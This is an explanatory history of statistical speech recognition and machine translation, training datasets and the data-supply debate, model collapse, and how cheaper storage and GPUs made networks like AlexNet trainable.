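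To test the effect of unknown words, the researchers gave the 5,000-word system sentences written for the larger vocabulary, in which 6.2 percent of the words were unknown to it. It got 10.2 percent of the words wrong. If it had missed every unknown word and made errors on the rest at its usual rate, the total would have been about 9 percent. The extra errors probably occurred because a wrong guess becomes part of the two-word history used to recognize the words after it, so a rare word can cause errors in the common words around it.

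The abstract of *Speech recognition by statistical methods* describes the approach as "information theoretical (rather than expert system)". The program estimated all its parameters directly from data.

### Translation as a noisy channel

In 1987 the group applied the same formula to translation, changing only the letters:

$$\hat E = \arg\max_E P(F\mid E)\,P(E)$$

To translate a French sentence $F$, the program treats it as an English sentence $E$ that the speaker had in mind but that came out in French. $P(E)$ is an English language model like the one for speech. The translation model, $P(F\mid E)$, requires examples of the same sentences in both languages, which came from the English and French proceedings of the Canadian parliament. The researchers wanted English as the output so that they could judge its quality, since none of them spoke French.

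Peter Brown and Robert Mercer led much of this work. In their talk *Twenty Years of Bitext* (2013), they recalled that the group first matched sentences with their translations by length, since long sentences usually have long translations. It then used the EM algorithm to find which words corresponded.

In a simplified example, a program learns from two sentence pairs, "la maison" with "the house" and "la fleur" with "the flower". At first it treats each French word as equally likely to come from either English word in its pair, so it counts half a link to each. Over both pairs, "the" has one whole link to "la" and half a link each to "maison" and "fleur". The probability that "the" translates as "la" is therefore 1/2, and the other two words get 1/4 each. "House" has half a link each to "la" and "maison", so each gets 1/2.

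In the next round, the program shares out the links again using these new probabilities. "Maison" is now twice as likely to come from "house" as from "the", so "house" gets two thirds of that link. This raises the probability of "maison" given "house" to 4/7, and that of "la" given "the" to 3/5. Further rounds push both towards 1. The program can match "maison" to "house" without being given the translation because "la" also appears in a sentence that has nothing to do with houses.

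Brown and colleagues presented the idea in 1988, published an improved version in 1990 and set out the full mathematics in 1993, with five models of increasing complexity. The simplest ignores word order, much like the example above, and supplies starting values for the others. The program took ten minutes to translate a ten-word sentence because French words don't always come in English order, so it couldn't work from left to right as it did with speech.

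### Resistance and results

An anonymous reviewer of the 1988 conference paper wrote that experts had recognised the statistical approach as mistaken by 1950, and that "the crude force of computers is not science". Jelinek later remembered this as a rejection, but Brown said the conference accepted the paper, and it did appear there. Brown also described DARPA meetings in the early 1990s where his group talked about statistics, others talked about grammar and meaning, and neither side understood the other.

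Statistical methods met more hostility in translation than they had in speech recognition. According to Green, Li's explanation is that speech recognition had the "alibi of acoustics", meaning people could regard it as an engineering problem about sound. Computational linguistics had been founded to solve translation, so success there without any linguistics threatened the whole discipline.

The early results were modest. An IBM system with a 15 percent error rate was the main attraction at a 1992 conference, but when a researcher asked Mercer how he would fix the errors, he replied, "I don't know whether MT will be a success or not," according to Language Industry Monitor's *IBM* (1992). In a 1994 DARPA test, the IBM system did about as well as Systran, an established commercial rule-based product, according to Ney (2012), in *The Statistical Approach to Speech Recognition and Natural Language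 Processing*. This result was only for French into English, and Brown later admitted that the group had been lucky in its languages and that Japanese would have gone much worse. Still, the group had caught up with Systran in about seven years, starting with no knowledge of French.

### Did Jelinek fire the linguists?

Jelinek is famous for saying that his system improved every time he fired a linguist. The remark goes back to a talk at a 1988 workshop on evaluating language programs. In *Outsiders' views of the value of linguistics*, a post to a linguistics mailing list, Cox (2010) traced it through Jelinek's 2004 slides to a 1988 paper on judging the quality of grammars, which may never have been published. The computational linguist Kenneth Church gives the 1988 wording as "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up", which doesn't mention firing. Mercer, who was in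 the group at the time, confirmed in 2013 that Jelinek had said it and added that it was true.

Jelinek did not dislike linguistics. As a student he sat in on Noam Chomsky's lectures and wanted to change subjects, but his adviser insisted that he finish his doctorate first. He called a 2004 talk "Some of My Best Friends Are Linguists". In 1987 he commissioned Lancaster University to mark up the grammar of a large collection of English sentences, hoping a program could learn grammar from it. He wanted ordinary native speakers to do the marking because he valued quantity over expert precision. In his 2009 speech he said that the field added linguists' knowledge "wherever it fits".

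His translation group did the same. Mercer typed in the forms of 12,000 French verbs, and the group wrote rules to rearrange questions and complex verbs before the statistical step. Knowing which forms belonged to the same verb let the program pool their examples, which made the counts more reliable. Brown said his group had never opposed linguistics and "just didn't know any".

### From words to phrases to neural networks

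IBM's models translated word by word, which fails when no single word carries the meaning. Ney gives the example of a sentence that reads literally as "I very happy with you at together" but translates naturally as "I enjoyed my stay with you". In the early 2000s researchers moved to translating phrases, which the program extracts from the word links and reuses whole. DARPA paid for work on Arabic and Chinese from 2001, and a European project from 2004 to 2007 built a research system for translating speeches in the European Parliament. By 2013 Google's translation service used statistics over sequences of five words.

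Neural networks then replaced these systems, first in speech recognition. Haigh recounts that Geoffrey Hinton and two students spent a few months at Microsoft from the summer of 2009 and matched a speech recogniser the company had worked on for more than a decade. Neural translation became competitive around 2014, and Google began switching its public translation service to neural networks in 2016.

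A neural translator usually estimates $P(E\mid F)$ directly, with one network in place of IBM's two models. As Ney pointed out, the two-part formula lets engineers train the language model on English text alone, which is far more plentiful than translated text. Neural systems gave up that advantage, but they still learn to translate by fitting their parameters to existing translations, as IBM's did.

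### Church's warning

Church helped bring statistics into the study of language, but by 2011 he thought the change had gone too far. In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, Church (2011) recalled that his generation had only wanted "a seat at the table". They were tired of problems that nobody could solve, text was suddenly plentiful, and funders who had lived through the second AI winter liked reliable results. So the researchers picked what he called the low-hanging fruit. They did this so well, he wrote, that little room was left for other approaches.

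Church's main technical worry was links between distant words. In "The man who said that the roads were icy is arriving today", the verb "is" has to agree with "man", eight words earlier, but a trigram model uses only the previous two words, "were icy". Longer sequences help a little, but most of them soon become too rare in the data to count reliably. Chomsky had proved in the 1950s that no model with a fixed, finite memory, such as a hidden Markov model, can handle sentences nested inside one another without limit. Church conceded that people rarely nest more than two or three levels deep, and that attempts to handle unusual long-distance links had broken more sentences than they fixed. He still wanted students to learn the objections and a good deal of linguistics, so that they would be ready when the easy gains ran out.

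He also revived Pierce's complaint that test scores revealed little about scientific progress. Li makes the related point, in the history that Green reviews, that DARPA's comparisons of systems on shared tasks favoured statistical programs partly because they were easy to test. That could partly explain why they took over so quickly. It doesn't explain the result of the 1994 translation test, where a rule-based product had the same chance to win.

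Church was right about trigrams, which neural networks have since replaced. He had also tentatively suggested that the 2010s would bring a return to theory and that translation would need ever richer linguistic descriptions, but the neural networks have no hand-written grammar. Language models now routinely handle agreement between distant words, which they learned from far more text than the 100 million words in IBM's largest collection.

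## Where did the training data come from, and is it running out?

The 100 million words in the IBM speech group's largest collection came from a lawsuit. The US government had accused IBM of monopolising the computer market, and the company had transcribed a mass of legal documents for its defence. Thomas Haigh points out in Communications of the ACM that English text a computer could read was hard to find before the web and widespread electronic publishing.

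In 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its largest model on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and averages about 0.8 English words. The model therefore processed roughly 26 trillion words, about 260,000 times as many as IBM had.

### Collections made by hand

The first shared collection for machine learning held only 1,800 handwritten characters. Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs made it in 1959 by scanning 26 capital letters and 10 digits from each of 50 people and storing them on punch cards. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes how Highleyman mailed the cards to Woody Bledsoe, whose recognition method had done badly on them. Bledsoe fitted his program to 40 of the writers and tested it on the other 10, which may be the first time anyone kept training and test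 data apart. The program still got about 60 percent of the characters wrong. A later group cut the error to 31.7 percent, while people misread 15.7 percent of the same characters. The group concluded that it needed larger and cleaner collections.

Text collections also started small. In 1964 Henry Kučera and Nelson Francis of Brown University released the Brown corpus, with 500 extracts of about 2,000 words each from American publications of 1961. They chose the mix to represent written English. IBM's collection was a hundred times larger but still too small to cover most three-word sequences.

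| Collection | Date | Size | Source of the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highleyman's characters | 1959 | 1,800 images | Handwriting of 50 people |
| Brown corpus | 1964 | 1 million words | American publications of 1961 |
| IBM's legal text | 1970s–80s | 100 million words | Documents from its antitrust defence |
| UCI repository | from 1987 | over 500 datasets by 2021 | Researchers' own data, mostly small tables |
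| Postal digits | late 1980s | 9,298 images | ZIP codes on US mail |
| TIMIT | 1988–90 | 6,300 spoken sentences | 630 American speakers |
| Penn Treebank | 1989–92 | about 4.5 million words | American English, marked up for grammar |
| Linguistic Data Consortium | from 1992 | hundreds of corpora | Universities, companies and publishers |
| MNIST | 1998 | 70,000 images | Digits by census staff and school students |
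| Google's word sequences | 2006 | counts from 1 trillion words | Public web pages |
| Common Crawl | from 2008 | over 250 billion pages by 2024 | Repeated copying of the web |
| ImageNet | 2009 | about 3 million images at first | Photographs found on the web |

The Penn Treebank came later than IBM's legal text but was less than a twentieth of its size, because people had to check the grammar of every sentence. A language model doesn't need such labels. It learns to predict the next word, which is already in the text, so any readable text can be training data. Language models could therefore grow with the web, while methods that needed labels had to wait for people to add them.

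### Shared tests

In the mid-1980s, when funders had grown wary of AI, a DARPA programme manager named Charles Wayne introduced stricter evaluation. He had the National Institute of Standards and Technology prepare shared speech datasets, and he judged the programme by recognition scores on them. TIMIT, one of the first, contained about five hours of speech, part of which was reserved for testing. Kenneth Church, whom Hardt and Recht quote, thought the plan got funding because it was "glamour-and-deceit-proof". He also recalled that researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

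In 1987 Jelinek visited Wayne's superior at DARPA to argue that the United States needed a large national corpus. Jelinek recalled that IBM could not hold it because owners of text would charge such a rich company too much. He suggested the University of Pennsylvania instead, and the Linguistic Data Consortium grew out of those talks. It still collects corpora and distributes them to researchers.

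Machine learning researchers who didn't work on language had the UCI repository of datasets, which David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, put online in 1987. He wanted to compare his own method with a rival one and thought it "ridiculous" that nobody had built such a service. By 1995 some researchers were complaining that it encouraged dull papers reporting tiny improvements.

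The handwritten digits of MNIST showed how useful a common test could be. In early 1999, the MNIST website listed a simple linear program, of the same kind as the ten-score digit reader, that misread 12 percent of the test digits. The best neural networks misread 0.7 percent. All the programs started with the same 60,000 training images, so most of that gap must come from the methods, which for some researchers included training on extra, distorted copies of the digits.

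TIMIT, a shared test for speech recognition, drew on a narrow group of speakers. About 92 percent were white, 70 percent were men, and most worked for Texas Instruments. A good score was therefore weak evidence that a system would recognize other people's speech well.

### How ImageNet was built

In *ImageNet* (2009), Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues set out to collect 500 to 1,000 good photographs for each of thousands of kinds of object. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns with the same meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that "chair" comes under "furniture". They typed each category's nouns into image search engines, then translated the nouns into other languages to find more pictures.

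Only about one search result in ten showed the right thing. The team paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to look at each candidate and decide whether it belonged. Workers make mistakes, so several had to vote on the same picture. Suppose each worker is right 80 percent of the time. If three workers all say yes, the probability that the picture is correct is

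$$\frac{0.1\times0.8^3}{0.1\times0.8^3+0.9\times0.2^3}\approx 0.88.$$

Five yes votes raise the probability that an image is labelled correctly to 0.99. The ImageNet team first had at least ten people vote on a sample of images from each category, then used the results to work out how many votes the rest needed. Almost anyone can recognise a cat, but confirming that it is a Burmese cat takes more votes.

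Hardt and Recht estimate that about 49,000 people from 167 countries worked on ImageNet over several years. The contest that made ImageNet famous used only 1,000 of its categories, and 118 of those were dog breeds. Computer vision researchers at the time wanted to test programs on categories that look alike.

When everyone tunes their programs on the same test images, scores can rise without any real improvement. Suppose a researcher writes a thousand programs that answer yes-or-no questions at random, keeps those that happen to score above half on the test set, and combines them by majority vote. The combination will score well above half on that set but only about half on new questions. With $k$ programs and $n$ test examples, the false gain grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$.

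To find out how much of this had happened, researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and another image benchmark, following the original procedures, and ran many older models on them. All the models scored clearly lower, but those that had done better on the old images also did better on the new ones. So the progress was real, but the scores exaggerated how well the models would do on even slightly different pictures.

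### The web

Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated in *Science* in 2011 how much information all the world's storage devices could hold, including paper, film and tape as well as disks. Less than 1 percent of that capacity was digital in 1986, a quarter in 2000 and 94 percent in 2007. Total capacity also grew about a hundredfold, so digital capacity grew more than ten-thousandfold in 21 years. Most of the digital capacity held video, music and duplicates, so these figures are a poor guide to the amount of useful training data. They do show how quickly people came to produce new material in a form that programs could read, and falling storage prices allowed them to keep it.

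In 2006 Google counted word sequences in just over a trillion words of public web pages. Through the Linguistic Data Consortium, it released the counts for every sequence of up to five words that occurred at least 40 times, including more than a billion different five-word sequences. University groups could now use counts from more text than most of them could have collected.

Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, went further and gave away the pages themselves. Its archive holds about 130 trillion tokens, and most openly available training sets for language models come from it. The raw pages include menus, advertisements, spam and many copies of the same article, so developers put a lot of effort into filtering them. Carefully filtered web text has produced better models than hand-picked collections did, so researchers no longer assume that books and scientific papers are much better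 training data than web pages.

### How much human text is left?

The research group Epoch AI has forecast several times when language models will use up the supply of text. In *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), it predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. Two years later, it moved the most likely date to 2028. *Will we run out of data?* gives two reasons for the change. Filtered web text had turned out to be good enough to count, which made the supply about five times larger, and models could train on the same text several times without much harm, which multiplied it by another two to five.

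The full calculation is in Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, a paper that they updated in 2024. They estimated that Google's index covers about 250 billion pages with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At about 4 bytes per token, this gives

$$\frac{250\times10^{9}\times7{,}000}{4}\approx 440\ \text{trillion tokens}.$$

When they allowed for uncertainty in each number, their central estimate rose to 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent range from 130 to 2,100 trillion. They judged that developers could use only 10 to 40 percent of web text without making models worse. After adding the benefit of training on the same text more than once, they put the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a possible range from 100 to 1,000 trillion.

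They then estimated the demand in two ways and averaged the results. One was to extend the past trend, in which datasets had grown 2.4-fold a year. The other started from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens needs $C = 6ND$ operations. Experiments at DeepMind had suggested that the best use of a fixed amount of compute was about 20 tokens per parameter, or $D = 20N$. Combining the two gives

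$$D=\sqrt{\tfrac{20}{6}\,C}.$$

They expected a training run of $5\times10^{28}$ operations in 2028, which would need about 400 trillion tokens, roughly as many as would be available by then. They gave an 80 percent chance that demand would catch up with supply between 2026 and 2032, and expected it sooner if companies trained small models on extra data to make them cheaper to run, as many do.

Developers who publish their dataset sizes have fallen behind that trend. Epoch AI lists about 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3 in April 2024 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 a year later. Growing 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3, datasets would have reached about 86 trillion tokens by April 2026, but DeepSeek's 2026 model used 33 trillion. The largest American companies don't publish these numbers, so their datasets may have kept growing.

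DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens equal 16 to 65 percent of the usable text on the indexed web, based on the central estimate of the web's size and counting each page once. The true share is lower, because DeepSeek's corpus also includes other material. But even if the share is only 16 percent, a company that started with 33 trillion tokens and used 2.4 times as many each year would reach the total in about two years. According to Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030*, public text could plausibly run out before 2027, but data as a whole would not run out by 2030.

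Elon Musk said that AI had "exhausted" all human data, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, spoke of "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes this and is literally right. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens (a thousand trillion), most of them not publicly available. Villalobos and colleagues thought this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand was growing so fast. Using it would also seriously violate privacy.

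### Websites that shut crawlers out

Site owners have also begun to withdraw text that used to be open. A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers (programs that copy web pages) to stay away. In 2024 a volunteer group that audits AI datasets, led by Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, checked 14,000 web domains that appear in common training corpora. It found that within about a year, robots.txt rules had closed off around 5 percent of all the text in C4, a widely used corpus, and more than a quarter of the text from its most important and best-maintained sites.

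The file is only a request, which crawler operators can ignore, and it doesn't affect copies that companies already have. The restrictions therefore mostly affect new text and developers who respect the request. They especially limit access to news sites and other edited sources, which developers want most.

### Buying, borrowing and generating data

Some AI companies now pay for training data. In 2024 they were signing deals for text from Reddit forums and news publishers, according to *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot data could run out of human-written text*, an Associated Press story published by Cheddar. DeepSeek lists both public web pages and data licensed from third parties as sources for its models.

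Paying people to write ordinary text would cost too much. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, and Villalobos and colleagues put their wages at hundreds of billions of dollars. Paying experts makes more sense for small amounts of difficult material, such as a hard programming problem with a test that shows whether an answer works. A model can attempt such a problem many times, so one problem can yield a lot of training data. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek's R1 model started from tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and generated trillions of tokens while attempting them.

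Developers can also build simulated workplaces where a program practices using software tools to complete tasks, much as developers of self-driving cars generate artificial traffic scenes. The Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi K2*, generated such tasks on a large scale and had the model practice in both real and simulated environments, in addition to ordinary training on 15.5 trillion tokens.

Pictures and video are another possible source, but estimates of how much they would add vary widely because nobody knows how many words of text a second of video is equivalent to. Villalobos and colleagues counted it as 30 tokens and concluded that existing images and video would not prevent a shortage. A year later, Epoch AI used other assumptions and estimated that they might enlarge the public stock of data tenfold or more.

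The largest potential supply is text written by models. OpenAI's systems were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. Most of this is chat and would be poor training material. Developers have tried asking models to write textbooks and stories for training, but this has been hard to do on a large scale. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (2026), a set of lecture slides, traces the growth of such collections from 7 billion to 400 billion tokens, while the largest models need around 10 trillion. Somebody has to decide what the model should write about, and a list of everything worth knowing can never be complete, a difficulty Cyc's engineers also faced.

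The slides recommend rephrasing instead. A model rewrites text from a real web page, such as a paragraph on California's electricity supply, in a form that is easier to learn from, such as a question and its answer. The facts and the unusual topics come from the original page, so nobody has to list them in advance. In the data released with *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open-source model family, web and question-answering text makes up only about a quarter of the roughly 21.6 terabytes. The rest includes rewritten text, worked solutions in mathematics, reasoning about code and games. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus of 8.2 trillion tokens, some of which other models generated.

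### Does training on machine-written text ruin a model?

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues gave the best-known warning in a 2024 *Nature* paper. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles and had it write a replacement dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that text and repeated the process for nine generations. The text became steadily worse. When they prompted the ninth-generation model with a passage about medieval church architecture, it produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They called the effect model collapse.

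When each model learns only from the previous model's output, rare content disappears first. If a phrase makes up one in a thousand of the items a model produces, a sample of 1,000 items will miss it 37 percent of the time. A model trained only on that sample never sees the phrase, and unless it happens to produce the phrase anyway, later models won't see it either. Common phrases survive and make up a larger share of the data.

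Errors also build up when each model learns only from the previous one's output. Suppose each model estimates a single average from $m$ examples. The first estimate has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/m$, where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the examples vary. Each later generation adds a new sampling error of the same size, so the total after $n$ generations is $n\sigma^2/m$, which grows without limit as $n$ increases.

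No developer trains models that way, though. Real datasets keep the old human text and add machine-written text to it. In the example, the newest batch is then only one $n$th of the data, so its squared error counts for only $1/n^2$ as much, and the total is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{n^2}\right),$$

which never exceeds 1.65 times the original error. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved a limit of this form for linear regression (fitting a straight-line relationship to data). In their experiments with language models and image generators, quality fell when new data replaced the old and stayed roughly stable when it accumulated. The cost is a dataset that keeps growing, so the tenth model has to process ten times as much as the first.

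A smaller amount of real data also helps. If every generation gets the same number of examples and a tenth of them are fresh human ones, the error in the example levels off at about 5.3 times the original. Similarly, when Shumailov's group kept a tenth of the original articles in each generation's training data, the models got only slightly worse.

These results make complete collapse unlikely as long as developers keep their human data, but machine-written text can still be less useful than the same amount of new human text. Villalobos and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on machine-written text gained less from larger datasets. The strongest evidence they found for using it comes from mathematics, programming and games, where, unlike with essays, a program can check answers and discard the wrong ones.

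Nobody can reliably tell how much of the newer web is machine-written. DeepSeek filters out pages that look mass-produced or built from templates, citing the risk of model collapse, but a fluent article written by a model could easily pass such a filter. Text from before about 2022 is safer, but its supply is fixed.

Outsiders can't check what developers do about this, because few say what is in their data. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examined the documents for 41 releases of models that anyone can download. The documents met the standard for stating the amount of training data for 37 releases, but met the standard for describing the mix of subjects for only three. Meta's 2023 report on the first Llama model named the model's data sources and how heavily it drew on each, but the company's reports on later versions did not.

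## What did cheap storage and processing make possible?

A learning program can use a large corpus only if someone can afford to store and process it. The "cheaper computers" that people often credit for this reflect falls in three separate prices, for disk storage, memory and processing. Disk storage keeps data even when the power is off. Memory holds whatever a program is working on, and it is thousands of times faster to reach than disk but costs far more per byte. Processing is arithmetic, which engineers measure in operations per second. The three prices fell at different rates, and each fall removed a different obstacle.

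### Three price histories

Most long price histories of disk and memory use advertised prices from the 1950s onwards, collected by John McCallum, a retired computer science professor. Our World in Data's *Historical price of disk drives* (2024) adjusts his disk prices for inflation, and Stanford's *Memory Prices* extends his lists to 2026 with the prices of the cheapest new products on Amazon.

The table's prices are rounded and mostly not adjusted for inflation. The disk and memory prices up to 2010 come from UT Austin's lecture slides *The Memory Hierarchy*, and the processing prices up to 2017 come from HumanProgress. The processing prices for 2023 and 2025 are derived from Epoch AI's data on chip sales.

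| Year | Disk, per gigabyte | Memory, per gigabyte | Processing, per billion operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | $500,000 | $8,000,000 | – |
| 1984–85 | $100,000 | $880,000 | $18,700,000 |
| 1990 | $8,000 | $100,000 | – |
| 1995 | $300 | $30,000 | – |
| 2000 | $10–50 | $1,000 | $640 |
| 2005 | $5 | $100 | – |
| 2010 | $0.30 | $60 | – |
| 2015–17 | $0.02–0.03 | – | $0.03 |
| 2023 | – | – | $0.03 |
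| 2025 | – | $4 | $0.01 |
| 2026 | – | $21 | – |

Individual entries in the table can be wrong by a factor of two or more. *Historical Notes*, a Canadian list of advertised drives, puts disks at about $200 a megabyte in 1980, less than half the table's price. The table gives a range for 2000 because *Storage Trends* (2002), an earlier version of the same lecture table, has a figure five times higher. These errors are small compared with the fall in disk prices, which was more than ten-million-fold.

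In the table, processing stops getting cheaper between 2017 and 2023, mostly because the table switches from consumer hardware to data-centre chips, which cost more for the same arithmetic. The last two entries also count 16-bit operations, which are less precise than the 32-bit ones that were once standard.

Prices also fell at different times. According to AI Impacts' *Costs of information storage* (2015), disk prices fell tenfold about every 4.6 years over six decades, then barely moved between 2011 and 2015. Bergal (2020) found that memory prices had fallen tenfold about every five years since 1957, but by only 15 percent a year after 2010. Processing kept getting cheaper. In Epoch AI's merged dataset of graphics processors, performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years from 2006 to 2021. So most of the fall in storage and memory prices came before deep learning took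 off, and the later gains came mainly from cheaper processing.

### Keeping and counting a trillion words

Cheaper storage and processing made it feasible for Google's voice search to use larger versions of IBM's trigram tables. In 2012 its language models covered sequences of up to five words. *Large Scale Language Modeling in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chelba, 2012) reported a model with a million-word vocabulary and 12 billion stored sequences, which Google had counted in as many as 230 billion words of text.

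At about six bytes per word, 230 billion words take up 1.4 terabytes (a terabyte is 1,000 gigabytes). At the table's prices, the disks to hold them would have cost $700 million in 1980, $11 million in 1990 and about $420 in 2010.

Reading the text was harder, because disks grew in size much faster than in speed. Stanford's *Technology and Operating Systems*, a set of lecture notes, lists a typical mid-1980s disk with 30 megabytes, readable at 2 megabytes a second, so a program could read all of it in 15 seconds. The 2015 disk in the notes held 2 terabytes, readable at 200 megabytes a second, so reading all of it took nearly three hours. Spreading the text over many disks and reading them all at once shortens the wait. A thousand such disks, each holding a thousandth of the 2 terabytes, would finish in ten seconds.

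When a thousand computers work together on a job, some of them will break. If each fails once in three years on average, a thousand of them have about one failure a day. Until 2003, Google's programmers had to write code to split the work and handle failures for every large job. In *MapReduce* (2004), Jeffrey Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat described a system that did both automatically.

With MapReduce, the programmer writes only two short functions. To count three-word sequences, the map function reads a piece of text and outputs each sequence with the number 1, such as "pay the invoice, 1". The system then sends all the outputs for the same sequence to the same machine, where the reduce function adds up the ones. No machine needs to process the whole corpus, and if one fails, the system gives its piece of text to another.

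Dean and Ghemawat tested MapReduce on about 1,800 ordinary PCs with cheap disks. Searching a terabyte for a rare pattern took about 150 seconds, including about a minute of start-up. Sorting a terabyte took 891 seconds, and only 5 percent longer when they killed 200 of the 1,746 worker programs partway through. Google also used MapReduce to count five-word sequences for its translation system.

Memory mattered once the counts existed, because a speech recogniser has to look up many sequences while the speaker is still talking. Suppose it makes 100,000 lookups for each second of speech. At the 2010 access times in UT Austin's slides, those lookups take 4 milliseconds from memory and five minutes from disk. If a compact format stores each of the 12 billion sequences in about four bytes, the table needs about 48 gigabytes of memory, which would have cost $4.8 million in 1990 and about $2,900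 in 2010.

The improvement was modest for the amount of counting involved. Chelba reported that larger models and more text cut word errors by a relative 6 to 10 percent, so a recogniser that got 15 words in 100 wrong would get about 14 wrong. By then, cheap storage had greatly advanced the counting method, and neural networks, which need far more arithmetic per word, were starting to overtake it.

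### Why graphics processors suit neural networks

Most of the computation in a neural network consists of weighted sums like those the digit reader uses to score each digit. Each unit in a layer computes one sum from its own row of weights, and the rows together form a table, or matrix. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 units has about 17 million weights, so it takes about 17 million multiplications and nearly as many additions to process one image.

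None of these sums depends on any other, so different parts of a chip can compute them at the same time. Training usually processes a batch of images together, which multiplies the number of independent sums. Backpropagation has the same form. It passes the errors backwards through the same matrix and computes the change to each weight as the product of an error and an input.

A central processing unit (CPU), the main chip in an ordinary computer, is designed for programs whose next step depends on the last one. Much of its area is used for predicting what the program will do next and keeping the data it is likely to need close by. An expert system like XCON needs such a chip, because each rule it applies changes the facts that decide which rule comes next.

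Graphics processors (GPUs) came out of video games, where the computer applies the same formulas to millions of dots on the screen. They give most of their area to simple arithmetic units that all do the same thing to different numbers. The GTX 580, a gaming card from 2010, had 512 units running at 1.54 billion cycles a second, each able to do a multiplication and an addition per cycle. This gives a peak of

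$$512 \times 1.54\times10^{9} \times 2 \approx 1.6\times10^{12}$$

operations a second. GPUs can also move data in and out of their memory several times faster than a CPU can, which matters because the arithmetic units would otherwise sit idle.

Until 2007, a scientist who wanted to run a calculation on a graphics card had to write it as a drawing task. That year Nvidia, the largest maker of graphics cards, released CUDA, a set of tools for writing ordinary programs for its chips.

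In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng of Stanford University trained a type of deep network that learns from unlabelled examples. The largest networks trained up to 70 times faster on a GPU than on a dual-core CPU. A four-layer network with 100 million parameters took about a day to train instead of several weeks. Sparse coding, another learning method, ran only 5 to 15 times faster.

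The factor of 70 probably overstates the GPU's advantage. In 2010, Victor Lee and colleagues at Intel carefully tuned 14 kinds of calculation for both types of chip and found the GPU only 2.5 times faster on average. Intel makes CPUs, so it had an interest in that result, but programmers had indeed often compared well-tuned GPU code with careless CPU code. However, neural networks rely heavily on matrix multiplication, which is close to the ideal task for a GPU, so an average over 14 mixed tasks understates their gain. The true advantage in 2009 was probably somewhere between the two figures, and a gaming card cost only a few hundred dollars.

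### AlexNet

By 2012 labelled pictures were available too, and the ImageNet contest gave entrants 1.2 million of them for training, in 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each test image, and it made an error if none was correct. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that no entry in 2010 or 2011 had an error rate below 25 percent.

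Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton (2012) entered the network now called AlexNet in the ImageNet competition and described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It had 60 million parameters in eight layers. The first five were convolutional, meaning they slide small patches of weights across the image, so a patch that detects an edge in one corner can detect it anywhere. Because the network reuses these weights at every position, the five layers account for only about 4 percent of the parameters but about 90 percent of the arithmetic. The other three layers connect every input to every unit.

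The team trained the network on two GTX 580 cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. Training took five to six days and went through all the images about 90 times. Memory was as tight a limit as speed. The network they wanted was too big for one card, so they put half of it on each and let the two halves exchange signals only at certain layers. They expected faster GPUs and bigger datasets alone to improve the results.

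AlexNet's error rate was 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Both learned from examples, but the runner-up used features that people had designed, such as summaries of the edges in each part of the picture, while AlexNet learned its own features from the raw pixels.

The 15.3 percent error rate came from averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger ImageNet collection of about 15 million pictures. A single network trained only on the contest images had an error rate of about 18.2 percent, measured on a separate set of images. So roughly three quarters of the lead over the runner-up came from one network that two gaming cards could train in a week. The rest came from extra data and from training several networks, which required more computing.

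### How long would it have taken earlier?

The cost of training AlexNet can be worked out from its design. Running one image forwards takes about 1.45 billion operations, and the backward sweep takes about twice as many again, for a total of 4.35 billion. Ninety passes over 1.2 million images makes 108 million images, so the whole training needed about

$$1.08\times10^{8} \times 4.35\times10^{9} \approx 4.7\times10^{17}$$

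operations. Epoch AI's database gives the same figure. Dividing it by a computer's speed gives the training time.

| Operations per second | Roughly what ran at that speed | Time to train AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | A good workstation of the late 1980s | 15,000 years |
| 1 billion | A desktop PC around 2000 | 15 years |
| 1 trillion | AlexNet's two graphics cards in 2012 | 5.4 days |
| 1 quadrillion | One Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, at peak | 8 minutes |

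The two graphics cards used to train AlexNet had a combined peak of about 3 trillion operations a second and ran at about a third of that, which is normal. Training AlexNet on a single PC from 2000 would have taken about 15 years.

In 1997 ASCI Red, a supercomputer that the US government built to simulate nuclear weapons, became the first machine to pass a trillion operations a second. It could have done AlexNet's arithmetic in under a week, but it cost tens of millions of dollars, and a graduate student would not have been given time on it to classify photographs. Falling prices changed who could run the experiment and how often. A new network rarely works the first time, and a team that has to wait a week for each result can try dozens of designs in a year.

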